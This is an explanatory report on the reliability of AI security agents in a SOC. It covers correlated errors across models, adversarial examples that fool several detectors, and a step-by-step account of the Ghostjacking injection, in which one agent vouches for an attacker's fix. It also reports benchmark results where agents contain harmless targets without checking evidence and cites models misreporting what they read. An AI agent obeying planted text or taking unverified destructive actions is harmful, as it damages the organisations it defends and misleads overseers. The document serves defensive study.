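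Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students called the experiment's programming process casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate. They also cited their own study of six programs, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults rather than joint failures, and so had never tested independence. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study that tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. But the NASA-led study and Knight and Leveson's experiment both used small programs written at universities, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications.

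Voting among three of the 27 programs still cut the average failure rate about 18-fold, from 0.07% for a single program to 0.004%. But that was more than 30 times the rate expected if the programs had failed independently, which was about one in a million.

### Language models that share mistakes

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that N-version programming is attracting new interest because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. A SOC could apply the same idea by asking several models for a verdict on each alert and taking a vote.

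Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, random picks would agree 12.7% of the time, and pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42.3% of the time.

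Using models from two different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. Allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on the first set and 6.6 points more often on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a defender who upgrades both models gets fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them coincide. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

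The latest results are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors. Some of the gap could also arise because a simple vote lets weak models outvote the best one, though a defender might not know in advance which model is best. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right.

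Models may appear to share more errors than they do when a test's answer key contains mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model got half the questions wrong independently, all 37 would miss a given question about once in 137 billion times. But some of the 160 questions were flawed, which is why the models agreed on them.

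These percentages don't carry over directly to alerts. If the only possible verdicts are "attack" and "harmless", two models that are both wrong must agree. The defender then needs to know how often both are wrong about the same alert, which is what Knight and Leveson counted. Agreement on a wrong answer matters more for open questions, such as which account an intruder used, because two agents that name the same innocent employee's account will seem to confirm each other.

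Shared errors also make a model less reliable at reviewing another model's work. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. A reviewing agent in a SOC would probably approve some of a triage agent's mistakes for the same reason.

### One disguise that fools several detectors

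*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether several weak defences against adversarial examples add up to a strong one. The adversarial examples here are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel them. Nobody was trying to make the earlier programs and models fail, but in this paper the attacker knows every detail of the defence and designs inputs to beat all of it.

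One of the combinations, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It reports tampering if the three results differ too much. The two copies should complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The designers reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues then tried to alter pictures so that they fooled the classifier while keeping the three results close together, and succeeded for every picture they tried. The changes had to be 23% larger than those needed to beat colour reduction alone for handwritten digits, but were smaller for colour photographs.

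The researchers then combined three detectors that had not been designed to work together, and counted a picture as caught if any one of them flagged it. The first was trained on whole pictures, the second was trained on the classifier's inner layers, and the third looked for unusual values in the classifier's last hidden layer. Fooling the classifier without any detectors took an average change of 0.11 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took an average change of 0.18, which was still invisible.

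To find out why the combination added so little, they built pictures against one detector at a time and tried them on the others.

| Pictures built to fool | Fooled the whole-picture detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

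The last-layer detector adds almost nothing once an attacker has beaten either of the other two. Those two catch most pictures built to fool the last-layer detector, but an attacker who targeted all three together still succeeded.

He and colleagues studied small image classifiers and assumed that attackers know more about their target than most do. Newer filters can miss the same attacks even when nobody searches for a shared weakness. The filters that Shah tested came from different developers, yet together they would have caught at most two of his 32 attacks. He and colleagues' results also suggest that more than 8.4% of attacks would get past Karanjai and colleagues' three layers if the attacker could practice against all three.

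### Antivirus verdicts that travel

Detectors can also fail together when one copies another's verdict. Antivirus companies exchange samples and can see one another's verdicts on VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through many vendors' scanners. According to a 2015 Reuters report reprinted by Lincoln Daily News, this sharing helped companies identify new viruses faster, but it also let them borrow from each other instead of finding malicious files themselves.

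Kaspersky demonstrated the problem in an experiment it published in early 2010. According to *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on its competitor ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity, Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors also flagged files from the falsely marked group.

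The experiment doesn't show that 14 companies copied everything Kaspersky reported, because several of those vendors flagged only one or two of the ten files. Another competitor responded in Panda Security's *Automated false positives* that the whole industry had this problem, including Kaspersky. A joint clarification on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, agreed that false alarms can cascade from one vendor to the next, but added that VirusTotal was not to blame. It also warned that the cascade can bias comparative product tests. A test that treats the majority verdict as the truth will mark down a vendor that correctly left a harmless file alone.

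If a detection by one vendor has a likelihood ratio of 100, three independent detections multiply the odds that a file is malicious by a million. If two of the vendors copied the third, the three detections together multiply the odds by only 100, although three detections appear on the screen in both cases.

In August 2015, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had exploited this copying to sabotage rivals, including Microsoft and AVG. Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* summarises the allegation that engineers inserted malicious code into an important file found on most PCs and sent it to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival products would start flagging the doctored file and, if it looked enough like the original, might delete the original from customers' computers.

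Kaspersky denied the accusation. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said it had run a single experiment in 2010 with 20 clean and useless files, then made the experiment public. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared malware data. His account supports the claim that vendors copied shared data without checking it, but doesn't settle whether anyone used this for sabotage. The 2010 experiment shows only that a false verdict could spread, which makes such an attack plausible.

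### An agent that vouches for a stranger

AI agents can pass on a false conclusion more persuasively than an antivirus product can, because they also write a justification for it. The Sentry version of Tenet's Ghostjacking attack involved two agents. Seer belongs to Sentry and analyses error reports. The other was a coding agent, Cursor, which can run commands on a developer's machine. According to SC Media, the attack worked like this:

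1. The attacker finds the address to which a company's software sends its error reports. Tenet found nearly 2,400 of these addresses in the code of websites and in public software projects.
2. The attacker sends a false error report to that address, with a recommended "resolution" that involves installing the attacker's software.
3. A developer asks Cursor to look into recent errors, and Cursor queries Sentry.
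4. Seer reads the false report and returns an analysis that includes the resolution as its own finding.
5. Cursor trusts the finding and runs the attacker's software.

Tenet, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the attack turned one AI into "an insider that vouched for the attacker to the next". Cursor could not tell from Seer's answer which parts came from Sentry's analysis and which from a stranger. An analyst might count two agents in favour of the repair, but both opinions were based on one report that anybody with the address could have written, so Seer's opinion did not strengthen the evidence.

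Tenet's nine-in-ten success rate applies to the Cloudflare version, not this one. But any agent that summarises outside text for another agent can remove the signs of where that text came from.

### Two checks that accept the same key

SC Media also reports that security software on the developer's machine treats an agent's actions as authorised. The agent runs under the developer's account, so a check that covers only the account's permissions will approve whatever the attacker gets the agent to do.

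Two attacks on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, show how one stolen identity can pass checks that look separate. An npm package can carry a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build service that produced it. A cautious customer might look for both an authorised publisher and a valid attestation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release of 9 September 2026 that had both.

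The attacker could already change the project's main code, perhaps through an infected developer machine, and edited the publishing instructions so that any change to the code started a release. The attacker then added the malware. The project's own build service built the package, signed an attestation that accurately named the attacker's change, and published the result. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, explained that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The malicious release remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that it had compromised any organisation.

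The same thing had happened on a larger scale in May. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of popular packages, and published malicious versions with valid attestations. The incident affected 84 versions of 42 packages. TanStack said nobody had stolen its npm publishing tokens.

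In both cases the attestation was genuine. It would have caught someone who built a fake package on another machine, but not someone who controlled the project's own build. CloudSEK recommends an alert on changes to the part of the publishing instructions that decides when a release starts. In the September attack, that change came 14 minutes before the build service could publish unattended, so an alert would have given the defenders a short time to respond.

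### A test for any pair of checks

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a pair of checks. Do they read the same field? Do they use the same model or training data? Does one copy the other's verdict? Do they run under or accept the same credentials? If the answer to any of these is yes, an attacker might be able to fool both checks by changing one thing.

Suppose the online shop closes an alert without human review only if two agents agree that it is harmless. The first agent reads the web server's log and writes a case file, which the second agent reviews. The shop bought the agents from different vendors, and they run on models from different companies, so the manager considers them independent.

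| Question | The shop's two agents | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Same field? | Yes. The case file quotes the browser identification string from the log | Put one false note in that string and reach both agents |
| Same model or training data? | Different models, but their training data probably overlaps | Rehearse on one model and hope that the wording works on the other |
| Copied verdict? | Yes. The case file opens with the first agent's conclusion | Fool the first agent and let it persuade the second |
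| Same credentials? | Yes. Both agents fetch records through one service account | Steal the account and, if it has write access, change the records that both agents read |

Using different vendors and models reduces only one kind of overlap between checks, and not completely. Sharing something doesn't always make a pair of checks unsuitable. Two checks can safely read the same field if an attacker can't write to it, and a shared service account does less harm if it can only read. The defender has to judge how easily an attacker could control whatever the checks share.

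Four answers of "no" would not prove independence either. The students who wrote programs 8 and 20 studied on opposite sides of the country and didn't copy from each other, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. The programs shared a specification and a set of inputs, and some of those inputs were hard. The defender should therefore also run a drill and count how often the checks fail together.

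Suppose the shop stages 200 attacks in a drill, and each agent misses 20 when it works alone. If the agents were independent, both would miss about two of the same attacks. In the drill, the reviewer approves 14 of the first agent's 20 wrong dismissals, so 14 attacks get through. The reviewer misses 10% of attacks overall but 70% of those the first agent misses. A drill of this size can reveal only strong dependence. Independent agents would share six or more misses only about 1% of the time, but three or four shared misses could plausibly be chance.

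The drill should also include some attacks that try to fool both agents with one planted note. If these succeed much more often than the other attacks, the overall failure rate understates how often the agents would fail against an attacker who adapts.

The shop could replace the reviewer with a check that compares the amount of data leaving the customer database with the normal amount. This would help more than buying a third agent to read the same case file, which would add little. The check would use its own account and never see the case file, so a false note in a browser string couldn't reach it. A developer's stolen password couldn't make a large export look small either, although a patient thief could still copy the records a few at a time.

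## How can an agent that may be fooled still act safely?

Filters and extra checks reduce how often an attacker fools a security agent, but the defender also has to decide how much a fooled agent is allowed to do. The online shop goes offline if a forged alert leads the agent to isolate its database server, and a thief keeps copying customer records if the agent dismisses a genuine alert. How tightly an organisation needs to restrict an agent depends partly on how carefully the agent checks the evidence for itself.

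### Whether agents check before they act

In Barnes's simulator, OpenSec, the defending agent has 15 steps to investigate and contain an intrusion. Every incident includes text planted to mislead the agent, and each piece of evidence is labeled untrusted, corroborated or verified. The scoring counts only the agent's actions, so an agent whose report recommends isolating a machine gets no credit unless it actually isolates it.

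In January 2026, Barnes reported results for four models on 40 incidents each. The models took at least one containment action in 62.5% to 100% of incidents, and made at least one wrong containment in 45% to 82.5%. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of containments came after the agent had looked up trusted evidence about the target. Isolating the right machine doesn't count toward this last figure unless the agent first found trusted records that mention it, because the agent may have been right by luck.

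A follow-up by Barnes, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), added four more models in February, marked with an asterisk in the table.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence | Wrong containments per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 0.79 |
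| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex* | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5* | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 0.69 |

Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat, but it often acted against harmless targets too. The share of actions that were wrong is lower than the share of incidents with at least one mistake. GPT-5.2 made 0.45 wrong containments for each correct one, so just under a third of its containments were wrong.

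Barnes thinks the models lack a habit of verifying before they act. The two models that looked up evidence most often, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also made wrong containments in the most incidents, so looking up evidence is evidently not enough to prevent them. A trusted record that mentions a machine counts as evidence in this measure even if it doesn't show that the machine is compromised.

GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the same mistakes, isolating the machine the attacker might move to next and blocking ordinary billing and personnel sites. Barnes suggests that it had learned a standard procedure in training and applied it regardless of the evidence. If so, an attacker who knew the procedure could try to trigger it. When planted text was disguised as a security advisory or a log entry, its contents appeared in the agents' actions at rates of 15% to 45%, depending on the model. For crude orders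 to ignore instructions, the rate was at most 7.5%.

Caution also had a downside. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents, and in all 15 the attacker reached the final stage, stealing data.

With 40 incidents per model, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Barnes's *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) also reports settings that may have hurt some models' performance. Answers were limited to 600 tokens, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used no reasoning tokens before answering. Barnes had no human analysts to compare the models with, and every incident contained a real attack, so the results don't measure how often an agent would act when nothing was wrong.

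### What an agent finds and what it reports

Wang and colleagues examined evidence-gathering in more detail with APTInvestBench, which contains no planted text. Their agents start with three unverified leads, one from a real attack and two from harmless background activity. They search the logs and write a report that cites individual records. For each of the attacker's actions, the researchers fixed in advance which combinations of records would prove it. About 70% of the actions need at least two records. Proving that the web server created a file, for example, might take one record showing that process 412 created the file and another showing that process 412 was the web server.

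The best models retrieve sufficient evidence much more often than the 44.3% average across all eleven models. With all logs available, GPT-6-Astra retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions, while the queries that every agent had to run at the start retrieved it for 16.4%.

The agents were then given only endpoint records, which come from the computers themselves. Among actions that these records could still prove, the share that the agents proved in their reports hardly changed, falling from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the second set of reports lacked sufficient citations for 35.5% of the actions proved in the first, and newly proved a slightly smaller number of others. In one case, an agent queried a web log that had been removed and never retrieved the endpoint records that proved the same action.

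Some of this turnover may be due to chance, because the researchers compared separate runs and an agent rarely investigates exactly the same way twice. Still, an attacker who disables one log source might keep parts of an intrusion out of the agent's report even though other logs prove them.

Agents also tend to focus on the alerts they receive. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised cloud machines, along with the alerts and scan results for each. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

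### Evidence that the attacker cannot write

Since agents don't reliably check for themselves, a separate program can check for them. It holds each proposed containment until the agent supplies a supporting record from a source that the suspected attacker can't write to. The program applies a fixed rule, so it won't make an exception because of a persuasive log entry. As with the *k*-of-*n* rules, the number of supporting records matters less than who can forge them.

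Manivannan and Alharthi apply part of this idea to cloud logs. Their system groups events into sessions by identity, credential, source address and resource, using only values that the cloud provider derives. The file names and browser strings a visitor chooses therefore can't affect which events the agent treats as related. They also want the system to shorten the visitor's text and mark it as data before a model reads it, but their prototype doesn't do this yet. AIOpsShield goes further by removing such text.

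The program needs a reliable way to tell where a record came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which one planted line claiming a trusted origin caused a simple origin check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the software attach the origin itself, by matching each result to the query that produced it.

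The agent also has to keep the label when it summarises its notes. Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, summarising kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust it. For example, "A web visitor claims that the server is infected" can become "the server is infected".

Researchers built software that records where information came from each time it moves between an agent's tools, memory and prompt. They tested it on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults without a false alarm, while a log of the agent's tool calls exposed 16.7%. The researchers chose the kinds of faults their records were designed to reveal, so the software would probably catch fewer of the faults that arise in ordinary use.

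Wrongly dismissing an alert can do as much harm as a wrong containment, so dismissals need a rule too. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and had language models sort its alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found.

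Canale then added a fixed policy. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In a complete system with this policy, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Whether the other 25 reached them depended on Google's Gemini 4, which dismissed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks.

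The policy accounts for only part of the improvement. In one simulation, giving Gemini 4 better-combined alerts raised the share of attacks that survived from 37% to 67% without increasing false alarms. The confidence rule saved four attacks across three simulations.

The policy doesn't stop an attacker who keeps changing the story either. Canale let an attacker rewrite a cover story after each verdict, for instance by describing a program as an approved debugging tool. Within eight attempts, a smaller Gemini model had closed 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated. The policy reduced this to 30%. A model's stated confidence offers little protection when it comes from believing a false story.

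An evidence rule can also prevent a justified response. In Wang and colleagues' test, the full logs could prove 97.3% of the attacker's actions, but network records alone could prove only 37.3%. A defender who has only network records and keeps the rule can't respond to the actions those records don't prove. The rule also doesn't help against an intruder who signs in with a stolen password, because the sign-in record is genuine.

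### A closed list of actions

A defender can also limit what the agent is able to order. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe such a system, modelled on the free security monitor Wazuh. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads an incident and chooses from six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the defender has prepared.
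2. The model supplies only the target, such as an address or a process number. A validator checks that the target has the right form.
3. The managing software inserts the target into a ready-made command. The model never writes a command itself.
4. Before the command runs, another check rejects programs that are not on an approved list and characters that could smuggle in a second command.

A list like this one would have stopped the agent in Ghostjacking's Cloudflare demonstration from changing the site's domain records.

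The system also has a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions. Without the filter, the model recognised 50 of 200 hostile texts (25.0%). With it, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. This gain came entirely from the filter, so it is not evidence that the action list works. Most of the 200 texts were adapted from collections of prompts meant to make chatbots produce harmful content, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a plausible false report.

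The filter raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When a smaller model selected which requests to send to the full filter, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the combination caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the action list separately, with 54 alerts from three staged attacks. The agent proposed 41 actions:

| Staged attack | Proposed actions | Result |
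|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action and right target |
| Remote-control program | 1 process to kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Should have disabled the account |

The researchers conclude that the system limited the effects of both kinds of error. But they had set it to require manual approval for every action, so it carried out none of the 41. The validator would have rejected the action against the wrong process because the target was not written as a process number. It would have accepted the four actions to block addresses, which would have left the attacker with a working account.

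The list controls which actions the agent can take, and the validator controls how the target is written, but neither establishes that the action is warranted. A forged alert naming the address of the shop's payment provider would pass every check, because that address is as well formed as a criminal's. The shop could add a list of addresses that the agent may never block, but then the agent couldn't block an attacker who used one of them. Limiting the agent to a closed list of actions also rules out useful repairs, such as installing a security update, unless a person steps in.

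### Temporary and narrow responses

Deleting a file is on the list above, but a defender can't always undo it. Quarantining the file stops it from running and keeps a copy. An agent that may be wrong should take the mildest action that would still interrupt the attack, and keep it in place only for a limited time.

The benefit shows up in how much evidence a response needs. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *B* the loss that the response would prevent, and *C* the harm it does if there is no attack. Acting is worthwhile when

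*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*

Suppose that isolating the shop's database server would prevent a loss of $100,000 during a real attack, but would cost $30,000 if done by mistake. Isolation is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack exceeds about 23%, or odds of 0.3 to 1. Blocking one outgoing connection for 15 minutes might cost only $500 if done by mistake. Even if it prevented only half as much loss, it would be worthwhile above a probability of about 1%.

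*PocketAgents* (2026) describes a narrow response. A monitoring rule flagged a web server, and an agent running on GPT-5.2 searched the server's telemetry until it identified the outside address controlling the intrusion. A separate program checked the format of the agent's report and whether the agent was allowed to take the proposed action, then permitted a single network block. The attacker got no further than the first machine and took no files. A block like this works when the attacker depends on one address, but an attacker with several can switch to another.

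A time limit on a block reduces the harm of a mistake that nobody notices. Ghifiardi's service, for example, restored access after 15 minutes. But an attacker who can forge one alert can usually forge another when the block expires. If the agent renews the block each time, the temporary response becomes permanent. Requiring new evidence from a protected source for each renewal would prevent this.

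Undoing an action may also leave some of its effects in place. Reconnecting a server doesn't bring back the orders that customers abandoned. The agent may also keep its false conclusion in memory and isolate the server again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of seven families of models in which a step was cancelled but part of the model's working state stayed on the server running the model. The leftover state changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, and clearing it solved the problem. They recommend giving agents permissions that expire quickly, and holding actions with outside effects in a queue where other software can check them first.

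### Limits on how much one decision can affect

A single false conclusion does far more damage if the agent applies it to every machine at once. To limit this damage, Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions their system can take in each round and impose a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. They did not measure the effect of either limit.

The two limits address different attacks. The waiting period prevents one forged alert from triggering the same action repeatedly, but an attacker can avoid it by naming a new target each time. The cap on each round limits how many machines that attacker can affect. If the shop lets its agents isolate two machines every ten minutes, forged alerts can isolate at most 12 machines in an hour.

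The software has to count actions across all agents and retries. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that restarts after a crash, or hands its task to another agent, can use one human approval several times. Each attempt gets a new single-use permission, so each looks legitimate. To prevent this, the software must keep a permanent count, outside the model, of how often the agents have used each approval.

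A cap also slows the response to real attacks. If ransomware, which encrypts files for extortion, spreads to 20 machines in ten minutes, an agent that can isolate only two leaves most of them connected. An attacker could also use forged alerts to make the agent reach its cap just before the real attack. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a person who can raise it, because either something is spreading or somebody is provoking the agent.

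### What a human approver can see

Most organisations in the 2026 surveys still require a person's approval for at least some actions. How well this guards against these problems depends on what the person sees. An approver who reads only the agent's summary can check only whether it is coherent, and a fooled agent can write a coherent summary. The agents that AIOpsDoom deceived even added true details to the false diagnosis.

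The summary may also omit information that would have changed the approver's mind. Wang and colleagues' agents failed to prove some actions from incomplete logs that they had proved with the full logs. When the agents had only endpoint records, in 27.3% of these failures they had retrieved sufficient evidence but left some of it out of their citations. When the logs had been kept for only limited periods, the figure was 55.6%.

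*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) specifies that an agent's case for containment should include concrete evidence such as log records, an explanation of how the action balances data security against keeping services running, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. This gives an approver more to question, but the agent still selects the records and writes the forecast. A forged alert about a fast-moving theft would lead to an alarming forecast and pressure the approver to agree.

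Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the surrounding software keep the record. An approval screen could use such a record to show the original entries, who could have written each one, and the results of a few standard queries that the agent didn't choose. For the shop's database server, one of those queries should return how much data has left it in the past hour.

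An approver also needs the power to stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent isolated the wrong one of two network gateways. A second agent had the correct process record, named the right gateway and objected. The lead replied that it had no authority to change the target and told the second agent to note the conflict in its own report, so the wrong gateway stayed isolated. Both were AI agents, but a human reviewer who could only record an objection would not have stopped the action either.

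Approval takes time and attention as well. Canale compared automatic containment with human review of every alert:

| | Automatic containment | Human review of every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

At ten minutes each, 76 daily reviews would take more than 12 hours. The automatic system was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. The reviewers were simulated, so the comparison doesn't measure how often real people would approve a mistake, particularly late in a long queue.

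### One alert, forged and real

At the online shop, the agent receives an alert that the database server is sending customer records to an outside address. The agent may block one outgoing connection for 15 minutes if a counter on the database also shows an unusual export. It needs a person's approval to isolate the server.

Suppose first that the alert is forged. A visitor has put a convincing report of data theft in a browser identification string and named the payment provider's address as the destination. The agent believes the report and proposes a block. The counter, which outsiders can't write to, shows a normal amount of data, so the software refuses the block and sends the case to a person. The person sees the counter reading and the origin of the report, and closes the case.

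If a large backup happened to be running, the counter would seem to confirm the theft. The address would pass the validator, the agent would cut the connection, and the shop couldn't take payments for 15 minutes. The cap would keep the agent from cutting other connections in the meantime. But a person who saw only the agent's summary might approve isolating the server too, which would take the shop offline.

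Now suppose the theft is real. An intruder with a developer's stolen password is copying 20,000 records a minute from a database of 600,000. The sign-in looks legitimate, but the counter shows the export. The table uses Canale's median times, rounded to 9 minutes for the agent and 29 for a person, and an assumed time of one minute for an agent that acts without any checks.

| Rule | Forged alert | Records lost in a real theft |
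|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates the server at once | Shop offline for an hour | 20,000 |
| The agent checks the counter, then blocks the connection | No outage | 180,000 |
| A person approves every action | No outage if the person sees the counter | 580,000 |

The second row assumes that the block holds until a person arrives. A 15-minute block that starts at minute 9 ends at minute 24, five minutes before the person arrives, and the thief could copy another 100,000 records in that time. The shop should make the block last longer than a person usually takes to respond, or let the agent renew it while the counter still shows attempts to export data.

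In this example, a real thief takes 160,000 more records if the agent checks first. If each stolen record costs the shop $1 and an hour offline costs $30,000, isolating the server at once is cheaper with up to five forged alerts for every real theft, and checking first is cheaper with six or more. The shop can't rely on there being five or fewer, because the attacker decides how many alerts to forge.
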